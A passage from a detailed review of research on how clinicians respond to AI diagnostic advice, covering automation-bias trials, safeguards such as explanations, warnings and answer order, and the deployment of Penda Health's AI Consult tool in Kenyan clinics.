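The mis-adoption rate was 17 in 48, or 35%, and the rescue rate was 110 in 171, or 64%. Physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% correct, but they could have done better by always accepting CORA's answer, which was right 87.5% of the time. The formula assumes that physicians keep their answer when they and CORA are both right. That was almost true here, as physicians abandoned a shared correct answer only six times in 473.

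The physicians and the tool were both wrong in 6.0% of decisions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 3.7%. The observed rate is 1.6 times that, above the limit of 1.2 that Amoei and colleagues propose, although the decisions concerned examination questions and not a hospital's own patients.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. When a physician had initially been right, CORA was wrong and no source seemed to support CORA's answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source did seem to support the wrong answer, the physician kept the right one in only eight of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who found CORA's answer convincing for other reasons may have read its citations more generously. Still,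 a citation that appears to support a wrong answer could plausibly lead a careful reviewer to miss the error. Visual explanations do not seem to solve the problem either. In a trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that such explanations did not eliminate the effect of biased advice.

### Who resists wrong advice

Wrong advice did far less harm in some experiments. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though it fell by 9.6 points among students.

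In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in prose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, reports that wrong advice explained this way lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

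The experiments' results might differ partly because of when clinicians saw the advice. The physicians in the Chanda experiment and the X-ray readers gave their own answer first, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggested rating as they read. But the experiments also differ in task, tool and clinicians, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that timing is the cause.

A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found thirteen studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Wrong advice often made clinicians less accurate, but they agreed with it less often than with correct advice, and it lowered their trust in the tool. Experts and more self-confident people resisted wrong advice better. Clinicians therefore detect some of a tool's errors, and how many depends on the person and the case.

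Physicians can differ widely in how they respond to wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 265 physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Among the 138 radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among the 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 42% were wrong both times and 17% rejected the advice both times. Some of those who were wrong both times were among the better performers overall. A hospital can therefore infer little about an individual doctor from an average mis-adoption rate, and nothing that Gaube and colleagues measured about the physicians predicted who would be susceptible.

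The effect of the advice also depended on the case. Whether the advice was good or bad made a large difference on X-rays with an abnormality behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors are known to miss things. Doctors would find it especially hard to supervise a tool that makes errors in the same places they do.

### Whether automation is the cause

In *NEJM AI* (2026), Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute Qazi and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that the trial shows the effect of inaccurate information in general, not of automation. An error in a textbook or a mistaken consultant might have misled the physicians just as much.

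The trial can't rule this out, because all the planted errors came from the same source. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show the same wrong text to two groups, telling one that an AI wrote it and the other that an experienced colleague did. They would also need a third group that received no advice. If the two advised groups did equally badly, the objection would be right. If the group told that an AI wrote the text did worse, something about automation would be adding to the harm.

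Gaube and colleagues ran most of that experiment in 2021. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Diagnoses were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the stated source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had written it, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses less accurate.

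This is good evidence for the objection, but it doesn't prove that the source is irrelevant. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the effect of the label fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.08), so the label may still make a modest difference. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but gave only correct advice. Physicians in that study were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

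An experiment that changes only the label on the advice also removes most of the differences between a tool and a colleague. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually consult a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and can question the colleague's answer. A tool may offer its answer on every case before the doctor has thought about it, and the doctor may have seen it be right hundreds of times. A fair test of automation would need weeks of use to reproduce that history.

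The missed cancers in the Nottingham experiment are also harder to blame on inaccurate information. The tool displayed nothing false on them but left them unmarked, and readers searched a little less and found far fewer of them. Even if a missing mark counts as a message that the area is clear, relying on it in place of a search is close to what researchers mean by automation bias.

The dispute matters less for patient safety. If clinicians pass on wrong advice from any source, they can't be relied on to catch an AI tool's errors, and patients can still get the wrong drug. Qazi's design can't establish that the result is automation bias, but the trained physicians in the study did worse when they were given flawed advice.

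The distinction affects which remedy to choose and whether to introduce a tool at all. If the problem is wrong advice in general, warning doctors about AI won't address the cause, but having them form their own opinion first may work whatever the source. Doctors already rely on colleagues, reference works and search engines that are sometimes wrong. If a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases replaces a source that is wrong in 8%, and doctors follow both equally readily, they will adopt fewer wrong answers.

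### How far the numbers carry over to practice

The experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, and they measured the damage against different baselines.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Accuracy when the advice was wrong | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, first-choice diagnosis | 50% in the flawed group | about 62% (estimate) | 90.5%, with error-free advice |
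| Dratsch and colleagues, by experience | 30% of the last 40 | 20% to 46% | 80% to 82%, with correct suggestions |
| Nottingham team, in AuntMinnie | 47% | 39% of missed cancers found | 71%, the same readers alone |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 52%, the same physicians alone |

A high rate of wrong advice greatly inflates the overall loss of accuracy. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 29 points and half of all advice is wrong, overall accuracy falls by about 14 points. If only 2.3% of advice is wrong, as in the lung pathology trial, overall accuracy falls by 0.7 points, and better decisions in the other cases could easily outweigh that loss. In that trial, the researchers counted harmful adoption of a wrong output in 12 of 5,264 readings.

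Frequent errors may also make *a* look lower than it would be in practice. A physician who catches an obvious mistake in the first two vignettes has good reason to check the rest, while a clinician who has seen few mistakes in a year of using a tool has less. People also tend to miss rare targets even when they are looking for them. The ten correct ratings in Dratsch's study imitated the growth of trust, but only briefly. In the pathology trial, errors were rare, yet harmful adoption followed only one in ten of the tool's wrong outputs, so this concern did not obviously apply there.

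Researchers also choose which cases get planted errors, whereas a real tool tends to fail on hard cases. In Chanda's study, physicians working alone correctly answered 73% of the questions that CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. A real tool's mistakes therefore often reach doctors who would have been wrong anyway, so they mislead fewer doctors than the same number of mistakes on easy cases would. However, planted mistakes may be cruder than real ones and easier to spot.

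Written cases could bias the result in either direction. Errors are easier to find in a vignette than on a ward because the relevant facts are on one page and nobody interrupts the reader. But the doctor cannot examine the patient or ask about the stairs at home, and so loses the main source of information that the tool lacks. The net effect probably depends on the error, since written cases make a wrong dose easier to catch but a wrong assumption about the patient's life harder to catch.

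The lack of a real patient probably inflates the effect of wrong advice, since a doctor in an experiment risks nothing by accepting it. But participants know that someone will score their answers, which may make them more careful than usual. Clinicians also accept wrong advice when treating real patients, as they did with misread electrocardiograms in a study that *Black Box Warning* cites.

The small samples make the results imprecise, and small experiments are probably more likely to be published if their results are striking. The small number of errors limits the results even more than the small number of clinicians. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in only three vignettes, and subtler or cruder errors might have given a quite different figure.

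GPT-4o is also an old model, but that matters less in a planted-error trial than in most studies because the researchers chose the errors in the advice. Newer models presumably give wrong advice less often, which would reduce the total harm. We don't know whether doctors would catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining mistakes, and a model whose explanations are more convincing when it is right may also be more convincing when it is wrong.

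## Trials of the clinician and the tool together, and of safeguards

Wrong advice misleads clinicians, but most of a decent tool's advice is right, so a hospital also needs to know how the clinician and the tool perform together on an ordinary mix of cases. A full comparison scores the clinician alone, the tool alone, and the clinician with the tool. If the pair does better than the clinician alone but worse than the tool alone, the clinician's overrides do more harm than good, at least on the facts the trial supplies.

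### Whether the pair beats either member

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). One group could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources, and the other had only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Having GPT-4 available therefore improved physicians' scores little, if at all, even though the model was better at these cases than they were.

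*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that one proposed explanation was the physicians' lack of skill and experience in prompting. About a third of them had never used generative AI. GPT-4 is long out of date and doctors have had more practice since, so the 2-point result is mainly of historical interest. But later trials with newer models have still found doctor-and-model pairs that do worse than the model alone.

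Similar gaps appear with other kinds of AI and outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with an AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. However, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, looked at 52 clinical studies and likewise found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two rarely make full use of each other's strengths.

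There are too few trials of language models to say much about them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. Only two had comparable scores for diagnosis and management. In those two, clinicians with a model scored 4.9 points higher than clinicians without one (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). But the prediction interval, which estimates where a further study's result would fall, ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from this about what would happen on its own wards. The models also improved the quality of documentation, although factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

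Trials are scarce even though much research has been published. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

The benefit also depends on who uses the tool. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* selected 45 studies from 5,850 and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though the studies did not all agree. This may be because experienced clinicians make fewer errors for a tool to correct. A trial that recruits mostly junior doctors could therefore overstate the benefit for senior ones.

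### What assisted physicians leave out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with a newer model, and its mid-2026 version covers recent systems. The paper first introduces NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. For each case, three physicians rated how much good or harm each of a long list of possible actions would do. The benchmark measures the AI system's own errors, which are recommending a harmful action (commission) or leaving out one that the patient needs (omission). An omission becomes the clinician's error too if the clinician does not notice it. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

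Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. A doctor who followed the advice as a complete plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

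In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, after drugs to dampen the reaction. A doctor can see that second recommendation and question it, but if an answer left out the referral, the doctor would have to think of it unprompted.

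The benchmark may overstate the number of omissions. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may have left out because the question did not seem to call for them. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the rates as indicators for this set of cases, not as estimates of how often patients come to harm.

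They then ran a randomised trial with 101 fully qualified generalist physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and the assisted physicians still scored lower than the leading models did alone.

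In the chat logs, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan, which may explain the result. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. Adding everything GPT-5.4 recommended in the chats to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the actual plans or those recommendations alone. The physicians must therefore have thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 missed, and vice versa.

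This potential gain is a calculation, and a real doctor would have to decide which recommendations to keep. Some doctors may have left out advice because they thought it too obvious to write down or not worth the patient's trouble. Still, the main loss in this trial seems to come from doctors relying too little on the tool. A safeguard that only makes them more suspicious of it could increase that loss.

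### Explanations of the tool's answer

If clinicians could see what a tool's answer is based on, they might reject bad answers and keep good ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that the participants came from 13 US states, and that 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not.

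Each participant read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Some vignettes came with a prediction from a standard model, and others with one from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanation was an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. When the model was biased, the image could show the clinician that the prediction was based on something irrelevant. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

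The standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations, the drop was still about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, describes the protection from explanations as not significant.

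This is a strong test because a clinician who saw bone highlighted in the explanation had good grounds to ignore the model's opinion on the lungs. Perhaps many clinicians did not know how to read the images, or assumed any highlighted area meant the model had found something.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a later experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an image explanation to the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

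The scoping review of 45 studies found that explanations can even do harm, by raising clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Similarly, in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when its citations seemed to support it. An explanation also gives the clinician more to check, and a busy clinician may take its presence as proof that the answer is sound.

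### Warnings about doubtful advice

Clinicians can use a warning with less effort than an explanation, because it directly signals that the advice may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested two cues together. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families.

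Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues reversed about half of that drop. The confidence interval is wide, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it does not indicate which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, but only a trial with a separate group for each cue could confirm this.

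The result is also an average, so it does not show what physicians do when the light is wrong. A red light on sound advice may lead a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis. A green light on wrong advice is probably more dangerous, because it removes the doctor's remaining reason to check. Doctors could then do worse on that case than they would with no light.

Testing the light on planted errors probably makes it look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers put the mistakes in ChatGPT's advice, and there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own could be one that language models generally tend to make, in which case the other three may approve it. In the comparison of physicians and models that Amoei and colleagues cite, the models' errors were more like one another's than like the physicians'.

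Different models catch some of each other's mistakes. On NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's advice before they graded it. Advice revised by a different model scored 2.6 points higher than advice revised by the model that wrote it. But the gains depended on a strong model doing the final revision, and some combinations made the advice worse.

The reliability of a red light also depends on how much of the advice is wrong. In an invented example, the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of red lights are on wrong advice. If only 5% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 40 red lights on wrong advice and 95 on sound advice, so about 30% of red lights are correct. Doctors might reasonably start to ignore them. The other ten wrong recommendations would carry a lighter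 colour that encourages doctors to accept them.

A developer could also withhold doubtful recommendations, which *From model failure to system harm* lists as a way to reduce automation bias. This stops clinicians from following the withheld advice that was wrong, but they also lose any that was right, and may take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Who answers first

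Several experiments suggest that clinicians resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer before seeing the tool's. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in 70 US physicians, using the same vignettes and scoring as Goh's group. They gave GPT-4 custom instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. One group of physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group worked alone first, pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and then revised or kept them.

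Physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from what either group scored with its help. Much of the improvement came from fewer very poor answers, which may matter more for safety than the average does.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the group that saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most directly affect a patient.

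Everett and colleagues credit the custom instructions for a larger gain than the 2 points in Goh's trial. This is plausible but not certain, because only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. Also, the 75% and 82% are scores for the same physicians' first and revised answers, and a second look at a case might improve an answer even without a model. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell after revision in 8% of cases.

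Asking the physician to answer first keeps the physician's answer independent of the model's, but the physician's answer can then influence the model's. In the analysis of 58 cases described earlier, which comes from this trial, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model answered second, compared with 3% for lists it had produced for the same vignettes before seeing any physician's answer. For the recommended next steps, complete overlap was 52% when the model answered second and 24% when it answered first.

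The system's instructions told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's, but this did not work reliably. Since the model was supposed to list five diagnoses, repeating the physician's three left room for only two new ones. The sample covered only two vignettes, so the exact percentages may not apply to other cases, but the difference is large.

Each order therefore has a drawback. A physician who anchors on the model adopts more of its answers, right and wrong. This helps if the model is usually right when they disagree, which may explain why the model-first group did slightly better. A model that anchors on the physician repeats some errors it would otherwise have corrected, and it may also give false reassurance. Among physicians who answered first, 97% agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, although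 the model was often repeating what they had just told it.

Everett's trial did not plant errors in the advice, so it cannot show which order is safer when the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues found greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time, but wrong advice could still do more harm under that arrangement even if the average benefit is larger. In principle, software could keep the physician and the model from anchoring on each other by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the physician has committed to one. Everett's trial did not test this.

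Some tools advise continuously, so neither the doctor nor the tool completes an assessment before the other begins. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one that updates its suggestions during a consultation, based on what the doctor and patient say. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctor's questions determine what information the tool receives, and the tool's suggestions can change what the doctor asks next, so each could anchor the other.

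Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The design gave the tool an advantage, because doctors working without it could not look anything up. Consultations with the tool took 10.7% longer. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the tool.

The design also gives an estimate of over-reliance. The tool ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could see how often doctors made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion. When the tool's leading suggestion was wrong, 38.8% of unassisted doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 55.8% of those who could see it. Without that comparison, the tool would appear responsible for many errors that doctors make on their own. The 17-point difference is a plausible estimate of the harm from seeing the suggestion,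 but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

### Training

Two trials in Pakistan of physicians trained in AI seem to conflict. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six vignettes after training in the capabilities and limits of language models. Those who could use a model scored 71.4%, and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, trained physicians did substantially worse when half of the cases came with flawed advice.

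The results are compatible because the first trial compared a model's ordinary advice with no model, while the second compared flawed advice with error-free advice. A doctor who readily follows a model will do much better when it is mostly right and much worse when it is wrong. Training that makes doctors more willing to use a model could increase both effects.

The trial with the 27.5-point gain had no untrained group either. Training may partly explain why its gain was far larger than the 2 points in Goh's trial. But the Pakistani physicians without a model scored only 42.6%, against a median of 74% in Goh's trial, so they had much more room to improve. The two trials also used different models and participants. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise physicians to receive it or not, then give both groups a mix of sound and flawed advice.

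Such physicians might still do better with flawed advice than with none. In Qazi's first trial, those given the flawed set of advice averaged 73.3%, while physicians without a model in the other trial scored 42.6%. The comparison is loose, because physicians with unaltered advice also scored higher in Qazi's trial (84.9%, compared with 71.4%), which suggests easier cases, stronger physicians or more generous scoring. Still, a large drop in scores from wrong advice does not by itself show that a hospital should do without the tool.

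Even after training, physicians using the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so they were still leaving out or overriding a lot of its useful advice.

### Correcting the model

A clinician who notices an error can also tell the model about it. This matters when the model will keep advising on the same patient, because a mistake in one plan can carry over into the next. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens after the model is told. The study replayed 300 cases step by step, 192 of them hospital admissions for heart conditions. At each step, an AI system was given only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, and it recommended tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient.

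The systems often made unsafe decisions before reaching the right diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary frontier model, ended with an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the admissions it handled. In 35.2% of those, at least one earlier decision could have caused the patient moderate or severe harm. Across all systems tested on the same hospital's cases, the most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, which agrees with the NOHARM results.

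The researchers then froze 150 cases at the first error and continued each one several times with different feedback. Feedback that only rejected the decision and told the model to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors by the next step. A structured correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6%, and the same content in ordinary prose resolved 72.6%. A button that only lets a clinician reject an output therefore seems unlikely to correct the model.

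However, a resolved error did not always mean a safe plan. Of every 100 errors given a reasoned correction, about 74 disappeared, but only 40 cases went on to a defensible decision with no new unsafe problem within two steps. New, unrelated and potentially unsafe elements followed 30.2% of reasoned corrections and 19.7% of bare rejections, a difference of 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1).

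Clinical reviewers found few corrections that were themselves risky. The researchers think the model instead kept applying a correction after new results had made it out of date. In support of this, claims unsupported by current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a reasoned correction and 13% after a bare rejection. A clinician who has corrected a model should therefore check its next few recommendations at least as carefully as before.

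The study supplied the corrections, so the 73.6% measures how models respond to good feedback, not how often clinicians give it. In practice, a clinician would have to notice the error, know the right action and find time to explain it. A clinician who knows the right action has solved the immediate problem and could simply act. Four of the seven systems were open models with no more than 27 billion parameters, or an agent built on one. The study used only these four in two of its three sets of cases. A frontier model might handle corrections better.

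The harm figures depend on who judges the harm. Ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm was only slightly better than chance. A language model used as a judge rated 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physician reference standard. If a hospital used such a judge to control a traffic light, the light would turn red about twice as often as physicians thought it should.

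### Safeguards compared

The trials used different scores and comparisons, so the sizes of the effects in the table do not rank the safeguards.

| Safeguard tested | Effect | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Image explanations (Jabbour and colleagues) | A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and about nine with them | Whether clinicians would do better after learning to read the images |
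| Benchmark accuracy and a traffic light from three other models (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*) | Diagnostic reasoning improved by 7.6 points, with errors planted in half of the cases | The effect of each cue alone, of a wrong rating, and of rarer errors |
| Review of one model's advice by a different model (Wu and colleagues) | Advice scored 2.6 points higher than after self-review | Whether physicians make better plans with the reviewed advice |
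| Physician answers before the model (Everett and colleagues) | 82%, compared with 85% when the model answered first; the difference was not significant | Which order is safer when the advice is wrong, and whether a model that cannot see the physician's answer would help more |
| Training in language models (two trials in Pakistan) | Trained physicians gained 27.5 points from a model's ordinary advice and scored 14.0 points lower with a flawed set than with an error-free one | The effect of training itself, since neither trial had an untrained group |
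| Reasoned correction of the model (Chen, Jiang and colleagues) | 73.6% of errors resolved, compared with 24.8% after a bare rejection; new unsafe elements followed 30.2% and 19.7% | How often clinicians at work notice an error and write a correction this good |

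## Language-model advice in working clinics

In most of the experiments described so far, no real patient's treatment depended on the clinician's answer. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a language model in ordinary consultations, and researchers have studied its use there several times. The clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of these patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a physician.

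### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, comments on what the clinical officer has written. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, the officer had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. The fullest prompt returned several paragraphs on diagnosis, tests and treatment, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Officers used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice, so Penda replaced it in January 2025 with one that runs automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the newer version works:

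1. The officer fills in the electronic record: the main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the drugs.
2. Each time the officer leaves one of these fields, the software sends what the record contains so far to GPT-4o.
3. Standing instructions give the model the clinic's circumstances, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of problems that deserve each colour of alert.
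4. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
5. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.
6. The officer changes the record or leaves it as it is. After a change, the model checks again.

In one case, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The timing of the check mattered. Penda first ran it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rule on gaps in the patient's history, which triggered too many red alerts in early versions. Missing vital signs always trigger a red alert.

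Korom and colleagues call the tool a safety net because it checks every visit without being asked, interrupts only when it detects a serious problem, and leaves the decision to the officer. The officer has usually formed a plan before the advice arrives, which should make wrong advice easier to resist. But the tool reads only the record, so it cannot account for anything the officer leaves out.

### Fewer errors, and more attention to red alerts

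Korom and colleagues studied the new version's rollout in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to the tool, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates below are for the main study period, which began in March, and are calculated from the relative reductions and the numbers needed to treat (the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided).

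| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool seems to have prevented many errors, but about half of the visits still had a treatment error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. This disagreement makes the absolute rates doubtful, but it should not favour either group, because the raters did not know which group a visit belonged to.

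A greater difficulty is that the physicians rated records, not consultations. An officer who asked about allergies but did not write down the answer could appear to have missed a key detail. The tool prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better consultations.

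At first, officers mostly ignored the red alerts. Penda measured this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was red. It also ran the tool in the background for officers without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. In the first weeks, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so showing the alerts had made little difference.

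In March, Penda began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and each officer received their left-in-red rate and rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The relative reduction in treatment errors was 4% before the campaign, which could easily have been chance, and 13% during it. Penda had also made the software faster and the alerts more reliable in the meantime, so the campaign may not explain all of the improvement.

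Officers with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the tool's first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Officers with the tool seem to have learned what leads to a red result. Much of what they learned is probably good practice, although an officer can also learn which wording avoids a red result.

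Ranking officers by how often they leave an alert in red mildly penalises overriding, the sixth link in the chain of conditions for a reliable review. An officer who correctly overrides a wrong alert scores worse than one who gives in to it. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits in which the treatment check ended red, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. The colours are informative, but about a third of the red cases had no treatment error in the physicians' judgement. An officer who took a green tick as clearance would also miss errors in about a third of the green cases.

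The study found no clear effect on patients. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and their answers may be a poor measure of whether the treatment was right. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

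Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In another, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and reassessment of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. Such reports also depend on someone noticing that something went wrong.

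OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the records. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and ten worked for Penda, which had developed the tool with its record-system supplier. Both organisations had a stake in a good result. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have affected the numbers, but the study's framing is clearly favourable. For example, it multiplies the effect by Penda's 400,000 annual visits to give 29,000 treatment errors avoided each year.

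### Harmful advice in 1,469 records

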